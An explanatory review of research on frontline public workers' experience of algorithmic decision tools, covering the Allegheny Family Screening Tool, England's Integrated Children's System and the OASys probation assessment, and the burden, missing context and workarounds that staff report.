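# What frontline public workers say about algorithmic decision tools: added burden, missing context and proposals for redesign

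## Decision tools, frontline workers and the complaint about burden

A decision tool is software that gives a public worker a score, category or recommendation about a person's case. Researchers also call it algorithmic decision support (ADS). Child-protection staff use these tools when choosing which reports of abuse to investigate, job advisers use them when sorting unemployed people by how much help they may need, and probation officers use them when estimating whether someone will reoffend. The worker or a manager usually still makes the decision and is accountable for it. Researchers who have studied what staff in these agencies think of the software have heard many complaints.

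### Checklists, models and workflow software

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the most widely used tools in American child welfare agencies resemble simple checklists. The worker answers a short, fixed set of questions, such as how many earlier reports concern the family and how old the youngest child is. Each answer carries points, which can be added up by hand, and the total puts the family in a band such as low or high risk.

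Statistical models need less typing but are much harder to follow. Developers choose a recorded event to predict, and a computer uses records of past cases to work out how strongly each item in them is associated with that event. The software applies those weights to each new case to produce a score. Its input is mostly administrative data, meaning records that agencies already hold, such as earlier referrals, benefit claims or jail stays. A much-studied example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced in 2016. When somebody phones the county hotline about a child, a call screener runs the tool and sees a score from 1 to 20. A high score means a high estimated risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Removal is the model's prediction target, the event it is trained to predict. This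 target may differ from what the worker has to decide, which in this case is whether the county should investigate now.

Workflow software steers a case without necessarily scoring it. It fixes which form comes next, which boxes the worker must fill before moving on, and how many days remain. In practice the types of tool overlap. *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues, 2024) quotes a British interviewee on case management systems that convert a social worker's answers about an adult's needs into an indicative budget for care. The interviewee did not know who had set the weights. Workers do not always notice that they are using an algorithm. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena et al. (2021) interviewed American caseworkers who dealt daily with a scored assessment of children's needs and did not at first recognise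 it as an algorithm.

### Discretion and the case for containing it

Frontline workers, whom scholars also call street-level bureaucrats, are public employees who deal with people directly and decide on their cases. The political scientist Michael Lipsky, in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969), compared police officers, teachers and lower-court judges and saw the same predicament in all three jobs. These workers deal with citizens constantly, have a fair amount of independence and can greatly affect citizens' lives, but they are short of time, colleagues and information. A police officer who breaks up a bar fight, for example, may arrest both parties because there is no time to find out who started it.

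Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) developed the comparison into a theory. Workers with heavy caseloads ration their attention, sort people into types and fall back on routines, and together these habits become the policy that citizens experience in practice. Workers can do this because they have discretion, the room to judge a case within the rules. Lipsky doubted that reformers could remove discretion from these jobs, because many situations are too complicated for a set format and many call for a response to the particular person. Discretion also supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the worker can help them. Adding rules may not reduce it, since welfare regulations had grown so long, and changed so often, that staff could enforce them only selectively.

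Discretion can also do harm, as some of Lipsky's own examples show. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority tried to integrate its housing projects by taking the choice of tenants away from its staff. Applicants would get offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused them would go back to the bottom of the list. Many employees objected, particularly on behalf of the elderly white applicants whom the authority had traditionally favoured. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, processed the others routinely, and left inconvenient files missing. The plan failed. The episode could support the case for decision tools, since a score applies the same weights to everybody, but it could equally serve as a warning, because the Boston staff got around the rule through the entries and exceptions it depended on.

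Agencies now buy decision tools for reasons that Lipsky would recognise. Wassall and colleagues list pressure on budgets, rising demand, trouble recruiting and keeping staff, and a run of widely publicised failures in social work that turned the profession's attention towards reducing risk. Promoters offer more objective, efficient and accurate decisions, and better care without more staff. A British government blog post, Supporting Families' *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (2019), uses the example of Molly, a London social worker who takes calls from people worried about a child, to make the case. She has to judge which calls warrant further investigation, under intense time pressure and with incomplete information, and a human brain can process only so much. Lipsky had already counted further automation among the options open to governments short of money, but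 he doubted that society would hand decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats".

### Burden, and two kinds of context

In a short review of earlier studies, Wassall and colleagues set out three parts of the complaint. Frontline workers find the tools more of a burden than a help. Developers disregarded the context and the users. The interfaces, models (including their data and prediction targets) and organisational processes (rules, training and supervision) need redesign.

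Burden here means extra work or pressure that a tool puts on a worker. It comes in several everyday forms:

- Data entry: a social worker types the same names, dates and addresses into one form after another.
- Written justification: a supervisor overrides a high score, which means departing from what the tool recommends, and has to write out the reason.
- Checking: a caseworker goes back through a family's file to find out why the score is so much higher than the latest report seems to warrant.
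- Repair work, the unplanned labour of making a process function again after a tool has disrupted it: a job adviser spends the morning on the phone to restore an appointment that the system has cancelled.
- Pressure: a call screener hears that managers count disagreements with the tool, and follows a score that seems wrong.

Some of this work may be worth the time it takes. The designers of the Allegheny tool required written reasons for overrides because they wanted supervisors to stop and think. A record that takes one social worker an afternoon to write may be what a colleague needs a year later. So the fact that workers find a task tedious is not enough reason for the agency to drop it.

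The literature on this complaint uses "context" to mean two different things. Case context consists of facts about a particular case that the tool's data do not contain. One of Wassall and colleagues' interviewees gave the example of how a house feels when a social worker walks in. Use context is the conditions in which people use the tool: time, workload, rules, colleagues, and who checks the worker's decisions. Another interviewee recalled a technology company that could not imagine an office without a computer, while the care workers could not imagine an office with one.

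A model could take in every relevant fact about a family and still be useless to someone who has two minutes to read the result, while a quick and pleasant screen could show a score that ignores the one fact that matters. Missing case context calls for better data, or for a worker with the authority to set the score aside. Missing use context calls for changes to staffing, procedure or the timing of the tool, and a more accurate model won't provide these. The two interact in Lipsky's bar fight, where a shortage of time (use context) keeps the officer from learning who threw the first punch (case context).

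### How researchers gather the evidence

Most of the evidence comes from talking to workers and watching them. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher asks everyone broadly the same questions and follows up on promising answers. In contextual inquiry, the researcher sits beside a worker, watches real cases and asks about each step as it happens. Ethnographers observe and question workers over months or years. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) draws on two years of ethnography among caseworkers. In design workshops, participants criticise existing tools or sketch better ones. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022) reports on seven workshops with 35 people who worked in child protection or had been directly affected by it. When the people who will use a tool or be affected by it help to design it, researchers call this participatory design.

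Samples are small, often a dozen or two people. A study of thirteen people can establish that a problem exists, trace its cause down to a particular box on the screen, and turn up things that nobody had thought to put in a questionnaire. It cannot show how many workers share the problem, whether the tool saves more time elsewhere than it takes, or whether decisions about families got better or worse. Answering these questions requires many case records, preferably compared with similar cases that staff decided without the tool.

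Recruitment also matters. Wassall and colleagues found their thirteen interviewees through the British Association of Social Workers. Nine accepted a personal invitation from its head of policy and research and four answered a notice in its bulletin, and the researchers acknowledge that the group may not represent the whole sector. People who answer such a notice may well have stronger feelings than people who do not. Interviews are also a weak way to study a tool's influence, because workers may follow a score more often than they realise. Observation can catch this. And if Lipsky is right, frontline workers want to keep their discretion and regard many attempts to limit it as illegitimate. They are the best witnesses to how a tool affects their working day, but they have a stake in how it is judged, as do the managers who bought it.

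### How well the complaint is sourced

Wassall and colleagues cite two earlier studies for the claim about burden. Kawakami and colleagues support it. They observed and interviewed thirteen call screeners and supervisors at one county office, who found it tedious to write reasons for overrides and doubted that anyone used them. Some of them, though, valued the score when they were unsure about a case.

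The other citation, *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019), supports the claim poorly. Brown and colleagues held workshops on the concerns of communities that child welfare algorithms would affect. The 83 participants included families involved with the child welfare system, employees of child welfare agencies and people who provide services to the families. Brown and colleagues mainly found that general distrust of the existing system contributes significantly to people's low comfort with algorithmic decision-making, and they suggested greater transparency and better communication. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) describes the same workshops more sharply, reporting that participants felt uncomfortable because the decisions centred on families' deficits, perpetuated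 bias and deepened distrust. These objections are serious, but they concern fairness and trust, and a tool that resolved all of them could still add to a caseworker's workload.

Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan co-wrote both the 2019 study and the 2017 report on how the Allegheny tool's developers built it. That gave them unusual knowledge of the subject, but also some stake in the study's conclusion that people's discomfort comes largely from the agency's reputation and less from the software. Nothing in the study suggests that this conclusion is wrong.

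Wassall and colleagues also cite research on electronic records in social work and probation, which supports the burden claim better. It describes staff who lose time with the people they serve because they have to enter data repeatedly. But this research mostly concerns forms and databases, and its findings may not apply to a risk score that requires almost no typing. The same caution applies to the paper's own interviews. All thirteen participants rejected decision tools for social work, but four of the five frontline practitioners among them had encountered little AI in their daily work, so their experience of burden came largely from other software.

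Wassall and colleagues' claim that developers disregarded context and users summarizes a small literature, which includes *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018). "Disregarded" is a strong word for at least the Allegheny case. In 2018 the county's developers added allegation type to the model because workers had asked for it, although the fixed categories still left out most of what a call screener hears on the phone.

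The phrase about redesigning "interfaces, models, and organizational processes" comes from the conclusion of Kawakami and colleagues' paper. They offered it as a direction for future research, based on what they had seen in one office, and had not yet tested any redesign there. They also limited their design advice to cases where an agency has good reason to expect that a decision tool will do more good than harm, a condition that others tend to omit when they repeat the phrase.

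## Forms and deadlines in English children's services and probation

Well before developers offered them machine-learning models, social workers and probation officers in England were complaining about software that structured their decisions. The Integrated Children's System (ICS), introduced in the 2000s, took children's social workers through standard forms and deadlines for each case but did not calculate a risk score. Prison and probation staff had the Offender Assessment System (OASys), a long form that also produces scores. This section begins with the ICS because it shows how forms and deadlines affect frontline work when no prediction is involved.

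### What the Integrated Children's System required

Victoria Climbié, an eight-year-old girl, died in London in 2000 after months of abuse by a relative who was caring for her and the relative's partner. Social workers, police officers and hospital staff had all come across her. Lord Laming's public inquiry, which reported in 2003, heavily criticised how the borough of Haringey had handled referrals and assessments. Ministers could reasonably conclude that social workers everywhere should collect the same information about a child, by a fixed date, and store it where the next worker would find it. The government had already issued a national framework for assessing children in 2000, and the inquiry strengthened the case for enforcing it.

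The ICS became the means of enforcement. The Social Work Task Force (2009), a panel that ministers set up after the death of another Haringey child, known in the press as Baby P, found considerable confusion among staff about what the ICS was. Strictly, it was a set of government requirements, not a computer program. It consisted of a model of how a case should proceed, a list of the data that councils had to hold, and specimen forms known as exemplars. Councils had to find software that complied, and about 95% bought it from outside suppliers, of which there were ten. Two social workers who both complained about "ICS" might therefore have been using quite different software.

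The timetable was the same everywhere. A case began with a referral, such as a call from a teacher. The council had one day to decide on a response and log it. If it chose an initial assessment, a social worker had seven days to see the child and complete the assessment. Complex cases went on to a fuller "core" assessment, which had to be finished within 35 working days.

The initial assessment form was typically ten pages long, with well over twenty free-text boxes on subjects such as the child's self-care skills and the family's social integration. Other forms were longer. A manager at Kent County Council, cited in CYP Now's *Social workers' IT system unwieldy*, counted up to 900 data fields.

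The software also controlled the order of work. *How Social Workers Spend Their Time* (Holmes, McDermid and colleagues, 2009) describes councils where some steps could not go ahead until a manager had recorded approval on the system. Staff could find a placement for a child, or pass a case to another team, only through the software. If the record was incomplete, the child did not get the service. Completing the paperwork for one review of a child in care set the reminder for the next, so a late form delayed the next review. The designers meant this trigger to ensure that essential work got done, but it also gave social workers a strong reason to spend free time on forms instead of visits.

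### What the evaluators and ethnographers found

The government commissioned an evaluation before the national rollout. A University of York team studied four pilot sites in England and Wales between 2004 and 2006 to see how the system worked and how it affected social workers, families and disabled children, and finished in May 2007. According to Digital Health's *Integrated children's system failed to prove itself* (2008), the evaluators had "serious reservations about the design and use of ICS", but the government had still not published their report eleven months later, by which time councils were already introducing the system.

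*An exemplary scheme?* (Shaw, Bell and colleagues, 2009) later presented the evaluation in an academic journal. The researchers' verdict was milder than the headlines. In the magazine Community Care, Bell, Shaw and Sinclair called the system promising and well-intentioned but said it had not been shown to be fit for purpose. Their evidence came from pilot sites where the software was new. They also warned that councils might end up with IT systems "too costly to scrap and too expensive to change".

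A second group of researchers, Wastell, White and Broadhurst, observed the system in daily use. *The Chiasmus of Design* describes their fieldwork, which began in 2007 in a London borough, an English county, a northern metropolitan borough, a unitary authority and a rural Welsh authority. They concentrated on fifteen teams that receive referrals and carry out initial assessments. They spent around 240 days observing staff and analysing their practice, read case files, ran ten focus groups and conducted 60 formal interviews.

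In four of the five areas, teams received far more contacts than they could manage. One team leader described having 50 in the inbox, all of which had to be cleared by the end of the day, and said the team was looking to close cases, not open them. In one area the software used traffic lights to show how long remained before a case ran over time. Staff coped by using rules of thumb. They sent referrals back with a request for more information or directed them to another agency, and they tended to treat anonymous referrals as malicious. Some routinely closed cases about children over 13, reasoning that these children must have lived with the problem for years and be resilient. In one area the first two reports of domestic violence in a family led to an automatic letter to the parents, and only the third led to a visit.

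Laming had identified the same habit of discounting anonymous callers in two other London boroughs that dealt with Victoria Climbié, whom a family friend had twice reported anonymously. The reform standardised the form and the deadline, but workers with full inboxes still had to decide which calls to believe.

Initial assessments had a seven-day limit, which applied even when schools were on holiday, health visitors were sick or families were out. White and two co-authors, summarising the study for practitioners, quote a team manager who complained that the system counted an assessment as late and had no box for explaining that a worker had visited several times without being let in. One social worker's manager pointed out that the form asked only whether somebody had seen the child, so the worker could answer yes if a teacher had. The worker replied that a teacher had probably seen Victoria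 Climbié too.

Some workarounds helped children rather than endangering them, but made the official figures wrong. For example, some teams logged an assessment as complete, which met the target, and quietly kept the case open for review until they were confident the child was safe.

The quality of the records also declined. In every area, staff had independently come up with "front and back-ing", which meant filling in the first and last pages of the form and leaving out the middle, which was meant to cover the child's development. Each sibling needed a separate record, so workers pasted in one account that would fit them all. One said that when a case was probably going to close, the text just referred to "the children". In one area the researchers read 65 records and found it very difficult to form a picture of the child from any of them. Mistakes were common, and the software locked each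 entry after 24 hours, so workers then needed special permission to correct it. They asked for this when a note had gone into the wrong family's file, but seldom to make a sentence clearer.

The evidence on discretion is mixed. *Children's services in the iron cage of performance management* (Wastell, White and colleagues, 2010) reports clear signs that it had shrunk, while *Technology, evidence and professional practice* (Shaw and Clayden, 2009) reports that it persisted and took new forms. Both may be right. Staff had lost much of their say over when an assessment ended and what headings it used but, much as Lipsky would have expected, they still decided which referrals to take seriously, and they now did so faster and with less in writing.

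Similar habits appear outside Britain. Philip Gillingham and Cathy Humphreys found in 2010 that child protection workers in Queensland, Australia, whose department required them to complete structured decision tools, often reached a decision first and then filled in the tool to fit it. After later studies of electronic records, Gillingham argued that managers' need for reportable data had tended to shape the systems, and that designers should instead begin with what practitioners do with information.

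The English fieldwork suggests that the ICS may have made children less safe, but does not prove it. *The Chiasmus of Design* states outright that the system increased the potential for error, while Broadhurst, Wastell and colleagues (2010), in *Performing 'Initial Assessment'*, say only that reforms of this kind may have done so. The evidence better supports the cautious claim. The researchers saw conditions in which mistakes become likely, but they did not count the mistakes or compare the teams with similar ones that lacked the software, and they describe their own tone as polemical. They also found that deadlines dominated even in teams with fewer referrals and more staff, but those teams managed without the same ingrained short-cuts. In overloaded offices, the deadlines led people to close cases they had barely looked at. Understaffing was therefore partly to blame, and a better form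 could not have fixed that.

### Time at the computer

Social workers giving evidence to an inquiry into the state of social work spoke of spending 70% of the job in front of a screen, according to CYP Now's *IT and caseload problems harming social work, inquiry finds*. Holmes and colleagues come closest to a before-and-after measurement of the system's effect on social workers' time, but their results are less clear-cut.

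Researchers ran 17 focus groups in six councils in 2001 and 2002, when social workers still kept mostly paper files. In 2007 and 2008 they ran 47 more in six other councils that had brought in the electronic Integrated Children's System (ICS). Both times, they asked staff how long they spent on each part of a standard case, defined as a child in council foster care with no additional needs. They separated direct work, such as visits and calls to the family, from indirect work, which included paperwork, travel, meetings and calls to other professionals.

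| Supporting one child in a settled placement, per month | 2001–02 | 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct work with child and family | 4 hours | 9 hours 25 minutes |
| Indirect work | 4 hours 30 minutes | 13 hours 13 minutes |
| Share of time that was indirect | 53% | 58% |
| Average caseload of a field social worker | 21 children | 14 children |

Paperwork had grown, as the workers said, but time with the child had also grown. Even in 2007 and 2008, staff consistently said that 80 to 90% of their time went on indirect work. Their own breakdown of that time supported this for care planning and reviews, but not for the ongoing monthly support of a child in a placement.

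The reported hours are questionable, though. Fourteen children at 22 hours 38 minutes each would take about 317 hours a month, but the same social workers reported a 46-hour week, or about 200 hours a month. Holmes and colleagues had noticed in another project that people in focus groups gave higher figures than staff who logged their work as they did it, because they remembered their most demanding cases. No council took part in both rounds, and the researchers had collected the data for a study of costs. They also point to other causes of the extra indirect work, including new panels that had to approve each placement and more meetings with other agencies. The increase in direct time is therefore no more certain than the increase in paperwork, and neither can be attributed to the ICS alone.

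The focus groups are more reliable on what was wrong with the software. In 20 of the 47 groups, workers had lost work when the system crashed mid-report. Some systems also logged workers out and discarded what they had typed if they stopped to take a phone call. A form about a child's placement that used to take half an hour took one worker a whole day the first time, although staff expected to get faster with practice. Teams for disabled children struggled with forms designed for children with a clear diagnosis. Another form had separate boxes for a family's income, housing and employment, although the worker wanted to explain how problems with each made the others worse.

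CYP Now's *Backlash from judges prompts rethink of social work database* reports judges' complaints that documents in the standard format did not give a full picture of a child's case or of the risk. Some judges refused to accept these documents, and social workers had to submit the information again.

There were also gains. One intake team told Holmes and colleagues that when a family came back to the council's attention, or a case changed hands, the worker could now find the history in one place instead of phoning every team that had known the child. Ministers had hoped for something close to this after the Climbié inquiry.

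### The Munro Review and what changed

The Social Work Task Force surveyed more than 500 users of the Integrated Children's System (ICS) and met practitioners and suppliers. It reported that the great majority of frontline social workers felt poorly supported by the ICS, while many managers found it helpful for monitoring performance. Hardly anyone wanted to go back to paper. The Task Force advised keeping electronic records but no longer using them to impose one model of practice, and letting councils run their own systems within simpler national requirements. The government began loosening its specification that year.

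In June 2010 the new education secretary, Michael Gove, asked Eileen Munro of the London School of Economics to review child protection in England. *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (Munro, 2011) traced the problem to other causes as well as software. Inquiries into children's deaths had tended to stop at professional error without asking what caused it, and many people believed that enough procedure could remove uncertainty from the work. Performance targets then focused attention on whether staff had followed the process rather than whether the child was better off.

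Munro recommended a radical reduction in central rules. The review said government should abolish the fixed timescales for assessments because they distorted practice. Local Government Lawyer reported that it also recommended ending the division between initial and core assessments. Munro still thought speed mattered, but argued that a council should be prompt throughout the time it is helping a child, not only in the first week. The review also said that inspectors should examine whether children had been helped, and that social workers would need better training to use the extra freedom well.

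Munro took advice from some of the people who had criticised the ICS. White sat on the review's expert reference group, and both White and Wastell joined its subgroup on computing. White had also been a member of the Task Force. It was sensible to use their expertise, but the findings of the ethnography, the Task Force and the review are therefore not independent of one another.

In 2010 the national guidance extended the seven-day limit to ten working days. UK Government (2011) then welcomed a review that, unlike earlier ones, called for less regulation, and ministers allowed a few councils to try working without the deadlines. In 2013 ministers revised the guidance again, replacing the two assessments, which had separate limits, with a single assessment to be completed within 45 working days. They kept the one-day limit for deciding what to do about a referral.

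The change did much more about deadlines than about typing. *Integrated children's systems* (2018), by Ofsted, the inspectorate for children's services, reported anecdotal evidence that councils' own record systems, which had kept the old name, did not always help social workers practise well. Community Care's *60% of social workers have work disrupted every week* included accounts, much like those from the 2008 focus groups, of systems that failed daily and of a whole assessment lost when the software timed out. Social Work Today's *Too much training on how to use IT systems* (2025) cites a British Association of Social Workers survey in which members estimated that they spent 80% of their week, or 29 hours, on computers and paperwork. The figure comes from a campaign to reduce that time, and past estimates of this kind tended to be too high. Still, one of Wassall and colleagues' interviewees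 said in 2023 that the sector's technology had been built to manage risk, not to help social workers do social work.

### OASys in prisons and probation

Probation officers were having a similar argument at the same time. The Home Office piloted OASys between 1999 and 2001 and then introduced it across the prison and probation services of England and Wales. Ministers wanted one assessment to follow a person from court to prison and back into the community, and the most intensive supervision to go to the people most likely to reoffend.

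An officer completes OASys from an interview and papers such as the court file and the record of convictions. The form covers the offence and the person's criminal history, housing, education and work, money, relationships, friends and lifestyle, drugs, alcohol, emotional well-being, thinking and attitudes. The officer scores most questions 0 for no problem, 1 for some problems or 2 for significant problems, and writes down the evidence for each score. In the original version, the software weighted the section scores and added them to give a total between 0 and 168. A total of 40 or less meant a low likelihood of reconviction, and 100 or more meant a high one.

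To assess the risk of serious harm, the officer goes through a separate set of questions about possible victims and then judges, without a formula, whether the risk is low, medium, high or very high. OASys therefore combines calculation with professional judgement, and the form ends with a plan for the sentence.

George Mair, Lol Burke and Stuart Taylor asked probation officers what they thought of OASys, the offender assessment system, for a 2006 article in the Probation Journal, *'The worst tax form you've ever seen'?* Officers complained mainly about the time it took, but opinion was mixed, and they also saw value in a thorough and structured assessment.

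Unlike the ICS, OASys makes predictions that researchers can check against later convictions. Philip Howard, a researcher at the Ministry of Justice, found in 2009 that two new formulas, one for violent reoffending and one for most other kinds, did better than the original total score. The prison and probation service adopted both formulas, which combine the officer's answers on matters such as drink, drugs and attitudes with the person's age, sex and criminal record. The scores are good at ranking large groups of people by how likely they are to reoffend in general, but less good at ranking them by how likely they are to commit violence. The most serious offences are so rare that most people with high scores will never commit one.

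The Offender Group Reconviction Scale, a much shorter tool, uses only age, sex and criminal record, needs no interview, and predicts general reoffending almost as well as the full assessment. If the score were the only purpose, officers would be right to resent most of the form. The rest of it is justified only if it helps them decide what to do, for example by recording that a man's offending follows his drinking, or that he is about to lose his flat.

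The service has responded partly by introducing shorter versions of OASys, so that staff need not complete the full assessment for everybody. Prison inspectors have still repeatedly found backlogs of prisoners without an up-to-date assessment. These prisoners can have trouble getting on to a course or moving to a lower-security prison, much as a child could wait for a placement while a social worker finished the record.

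In December 2024 the prison and probation service began piloting a replacement, called Assess Risks, Needs and Strengths, which it planned to introduce nationally in 2026. The new system will save officers time only if they have to enter less information or can reuse what colleagues have already entered, and a shorter form may leave out details that a parole board later wants.

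## What Allegheny County's call screeners said about their risk score

English social workers complained most about forms. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool requires very little typing, because a call screener who has written up a report of suspected abuse or neglect gets the score with a single click. Staff at the county hotline still found that the tool added to their work, and several doubted that the score had much to do with the decision they had to make.

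### How the score works

Before the tool existed, call screeners in Allegheny County were already required to consult the county's data warehouse, which links records from child protection, mental health, drug treatment and other services. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) why the county also wanted a predictive tool. Staff had trouble getting through the records of every parent, sibling and other adult in a household, and the county could not check that they gave the same facts the same weight. A father's criminal record might help prompt an investigation of one family and go unnoticed in another.

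The county invited proposals in 2014 and hired a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology that included Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Their first model ran from August 2016 to November 2018. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe the second in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. They used 45,801 records of children whom the county had investigated after a report between 2010 and 2014, and identified the children whom a court had removed from home within two years. For each child they had 451 items of data on the child, the parents, the alleged abuser and others in the report, including ages, earlier reports and placements, months in the county jail, juvenile probation, use of mental health or drug services, birth certificate details and the local poverty rate. A statistical method called LASSO dropped the items that added little to the prediction and gave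 each of the remaining 126 a weight. The team left race out, although the Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges in *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) that other items, such as criminal history, correlate with it.

The software ranks children by estimated risk and divides the ranking into twenty equal bands. A child who scores 20 is in the top 5% for predicted risk. In the designers' test data, courts removed about 55% of these children from their homes. When a report names several children, staff see only the highest score among them. This is why 24% of reports fell into the county's high-risk category, although the top three bands contain only 15% of children.

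*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes the score as intended to help staff recognise high-risk cases when the phone call leaves the risk unclear. But a score of 18 or more, in a report that names a child under 16, triggers the "high-risk protocol". The software then marks the report for investigation by default, and a supervisor who disagrees has to override it and justify the decision in writing. In late 2018 the county added a "low-risk protocol", which recommends no investigation when the score is low and all the children are older. Vaithianathan and colleagues call these defaults "nudges".

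### From the phone call to the supervisor's decision

Suppose a teacher phones the hotline because a nine-year-old often comes to school hungry and the mother seems to be using drugs. Neglect and parental drug use fall under General Protective Services, a part of Pennsylvania law that lets the county choose whether to investigate. If the teacher had alleged physical or sexual abuse, state law would have required an investigation within 24 hours, whatever the score. In 2017, 11,751 of the hotline's 15,768 reports were General Protective Services reports.

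The call screener asks the teacher what happened and who lives with the child, then searches the data warehouse and adds other members of the household to the report. Processing a typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes. The screener runs the tool only after that, and must do so before anyone can finalise a decision. In 2017, about one report in ten produced no score because the warehouse held too little information about the people in the report.

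If neither protocol applies, the screener sees a number on a bar that runs from green to red. If one does, the screen shows its name instead. The screener writes a recommendation and passes everything to a supervisor, who can investigate, decline to investigate ("screen out") or send the report back for more information. Sometimes staff must first carry out a field screen, a preliminary check on the child's safety. When the county introduced the tool, it required a field screen if the allegations involved a child aged three or younger.

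If the supervisor opens an investigation, another worker visits the home, speaks to people such as teachers and has to finish within 60 days. That worker never sees the score, because the county did not want it to influence later judgements about the family. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) report in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that call screeners before 2016 did not learn what became of the families they had assessed. Kawakami and colleagues found that such feedback was still scarce after the tool was introduced, so a screener who disagreed with a score had little chance of finding out whether the score had been accurate.

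The score comes near the end of this sequence, which caused trouble in late 2017. Several staff had left or were on medical leave, calls had increased, and the remaining screeners could not keep up. They began sorting reports as serious, possibly serious or probably not serious before doing the full research. Some reports in the last group waited a week or two before anyone ran the tool, which then rated them high risk. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that frontline managers had not reported the problem and that the department was lucky to notice it. It sent in extra support and began tracking how long each report took. English teams with full inboxes had sorted referrals in much the same way. A risk score could do little to prevent this while staff had to finish the slowest part of the job before seeing the score.

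### Two visits to the hotline office

Kawakami and colleagues, university researchers mainly from Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, spent about 37.5 hours at the office in two visits within two weeks, roughly five years after the launch. The county gave them access, but they analysed their material independently. They interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. Twelve of the thirteen agreed to be recorded, and their interviews averaged 47 minutes. The researchers also sat beside all nine screeners and two of the supervisors and asked them to think aloud as they worked.

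The researchers watched the screeners take 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation that involved a score. The two supervisors made 14 scored decisions in an hour and a half, or about one every six minutes. The researchers therefore saw the score used in around twenty decisions, all in one office. Most of the evidence on pressure, feedback and memorable past cases comes from interviews with staff. Earlier studies of the tool relied mostly on records of decisions, which show whether a supervisor agreed with a score but not why.

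### What staff knew about a family

Screeners and supervisors said they decided how far to trust a score mainly from the details of the allegation and the circumstances in which it was made. In one case the researchers observed, a screener set aside a parent's criminal record because the parent had stayed out of trouble for a decade and, in the screener's view, had started a new life. In a few others, screeners believed the score was high only because of repeated reports about the family. They suspected that these were "retaliation reports", in which separated parents use the hotline against each other, or that a caller had misread another culture's habits.

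Workers described other examples from memory. One family scored high, apparently because the report included the father, but the call screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff saw no other sign of danger and overrode the score. In another case, the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a relative who was visiting the child. The model had no record of the visit, and staff chose to investigate.

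The designers had already accepted part of this criticism. Their first version also predicted whether somebody would report the child again. They dropped that prediction in 2018, partly because a high score could reflect a custody dispute and screeners did not think the high-scoring cases needed investigating. But the new model still counted earlier reports as a sign of risk, so a long dispute could raise a family's score.

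The disagreement over truancy is harder to settle. One supervisor said that "truancy doesn't put a 15 or 16-year-old kid at high risk", and blamed such scores on the records the family had built up across a series of programmes. The county agrees that these records produce the high scores, but argues that the risk is real. When Vaithianathan and colleagues linked the scores to records from the local children's hospital, children in high-risk reports had about 1.7 times the odds of a later hospital visit for an injury, and similarly raised odds of a suicide-related visit. Both sides may be right, because a teenager can be in serious danger over the next two years even if a child-abuse investigation would not help. In 2019 the county was considering how to steer such teenagers towards other kinds of help.

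### Learning the score by guesswork

Most of the thirteen knew very little about how the tool worked. They remembered some training, years earlier, in how to run it and view the result, but few recalled anyone telling them which data it used or how much each item counted. One call screener asked the interviewer to explain it.

This seems inconsistent with the county's early surveys. Hornby Zeller Associates, which the county hired to study the launch, surveyed screeners in September 2016 and February 2017. In the second survey, every respondent felt adequately prepared, 94% said they understood what the score predicted, and 89% said they understood the data behind it. The percentages suggest that fewer than twenty people answered, and screeners could feel prepared without being able to say why a family scored 17. Staff had also changed. Four of the nine screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues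 met had never done the job without the tool, so they had probably missed the training at its launch.

The county told staff so little about the model because its administrators and the designers worried that people who knew how it worked would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted. Kawakami and colleagues accept that this is a real danger in child protection. But the policy was odd, because the county had published the model's full list of variables online and anyone could ask for the weights.

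Without an official explanation, the staff worked out their own. They would "gamble on what this score's gonna be" before running the tool, and discussed surprising results across the room, although each report officially had one screener and one supervisor. Some ran the tool without a family member, then again with that person included, and compared the scores. One supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data, and a call screener compared using the tool to "religious faith".

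Many of the screeners' guesses were right, including that repeated reports and younger children raised scores. They also thought a history of public benefits raised scores, although the designers had removed benefit records in 2018. They believed larger families scored higher, but Kawakami and colleagues point out that while more alleged victims, parents and perpetrators raise the score, more children lower it. The screeners may still have been right about the scores they saw, because the screen shows the highest score of any child in the report, and each extra child adds another chance of a high one.

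Withholding how the score worked did not entirely stop staff from adjusting their entries to influence it, as the county had feared. One worker, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, was reluctant to "go super crazy on allegations" in that field in case it raised the score unfairly. Staff who knew more about the score might do this more often, and a study of thirteen people is too small to rule that out. But the secrecy had a clear drawback, because several workers said they would pay more attention to the score, and know better when to trust it, if they understood where it came from.

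### Pressure to agree

In 2019, when asked whether caseworkers would be afraid to "defy the score", the county replied that only supervisors make the decision and that they have full discretion.

Staff had attended, or heard about, monthly meetings where the county's analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the high-risk protocol. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but several sensed that they had exceeded one in some months. A supervisor said that "someone's watching". A worker who helped colleagues with cases that combined a mild allegation with a very high score said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some said that they occasionally went along with a score against their own judgement.

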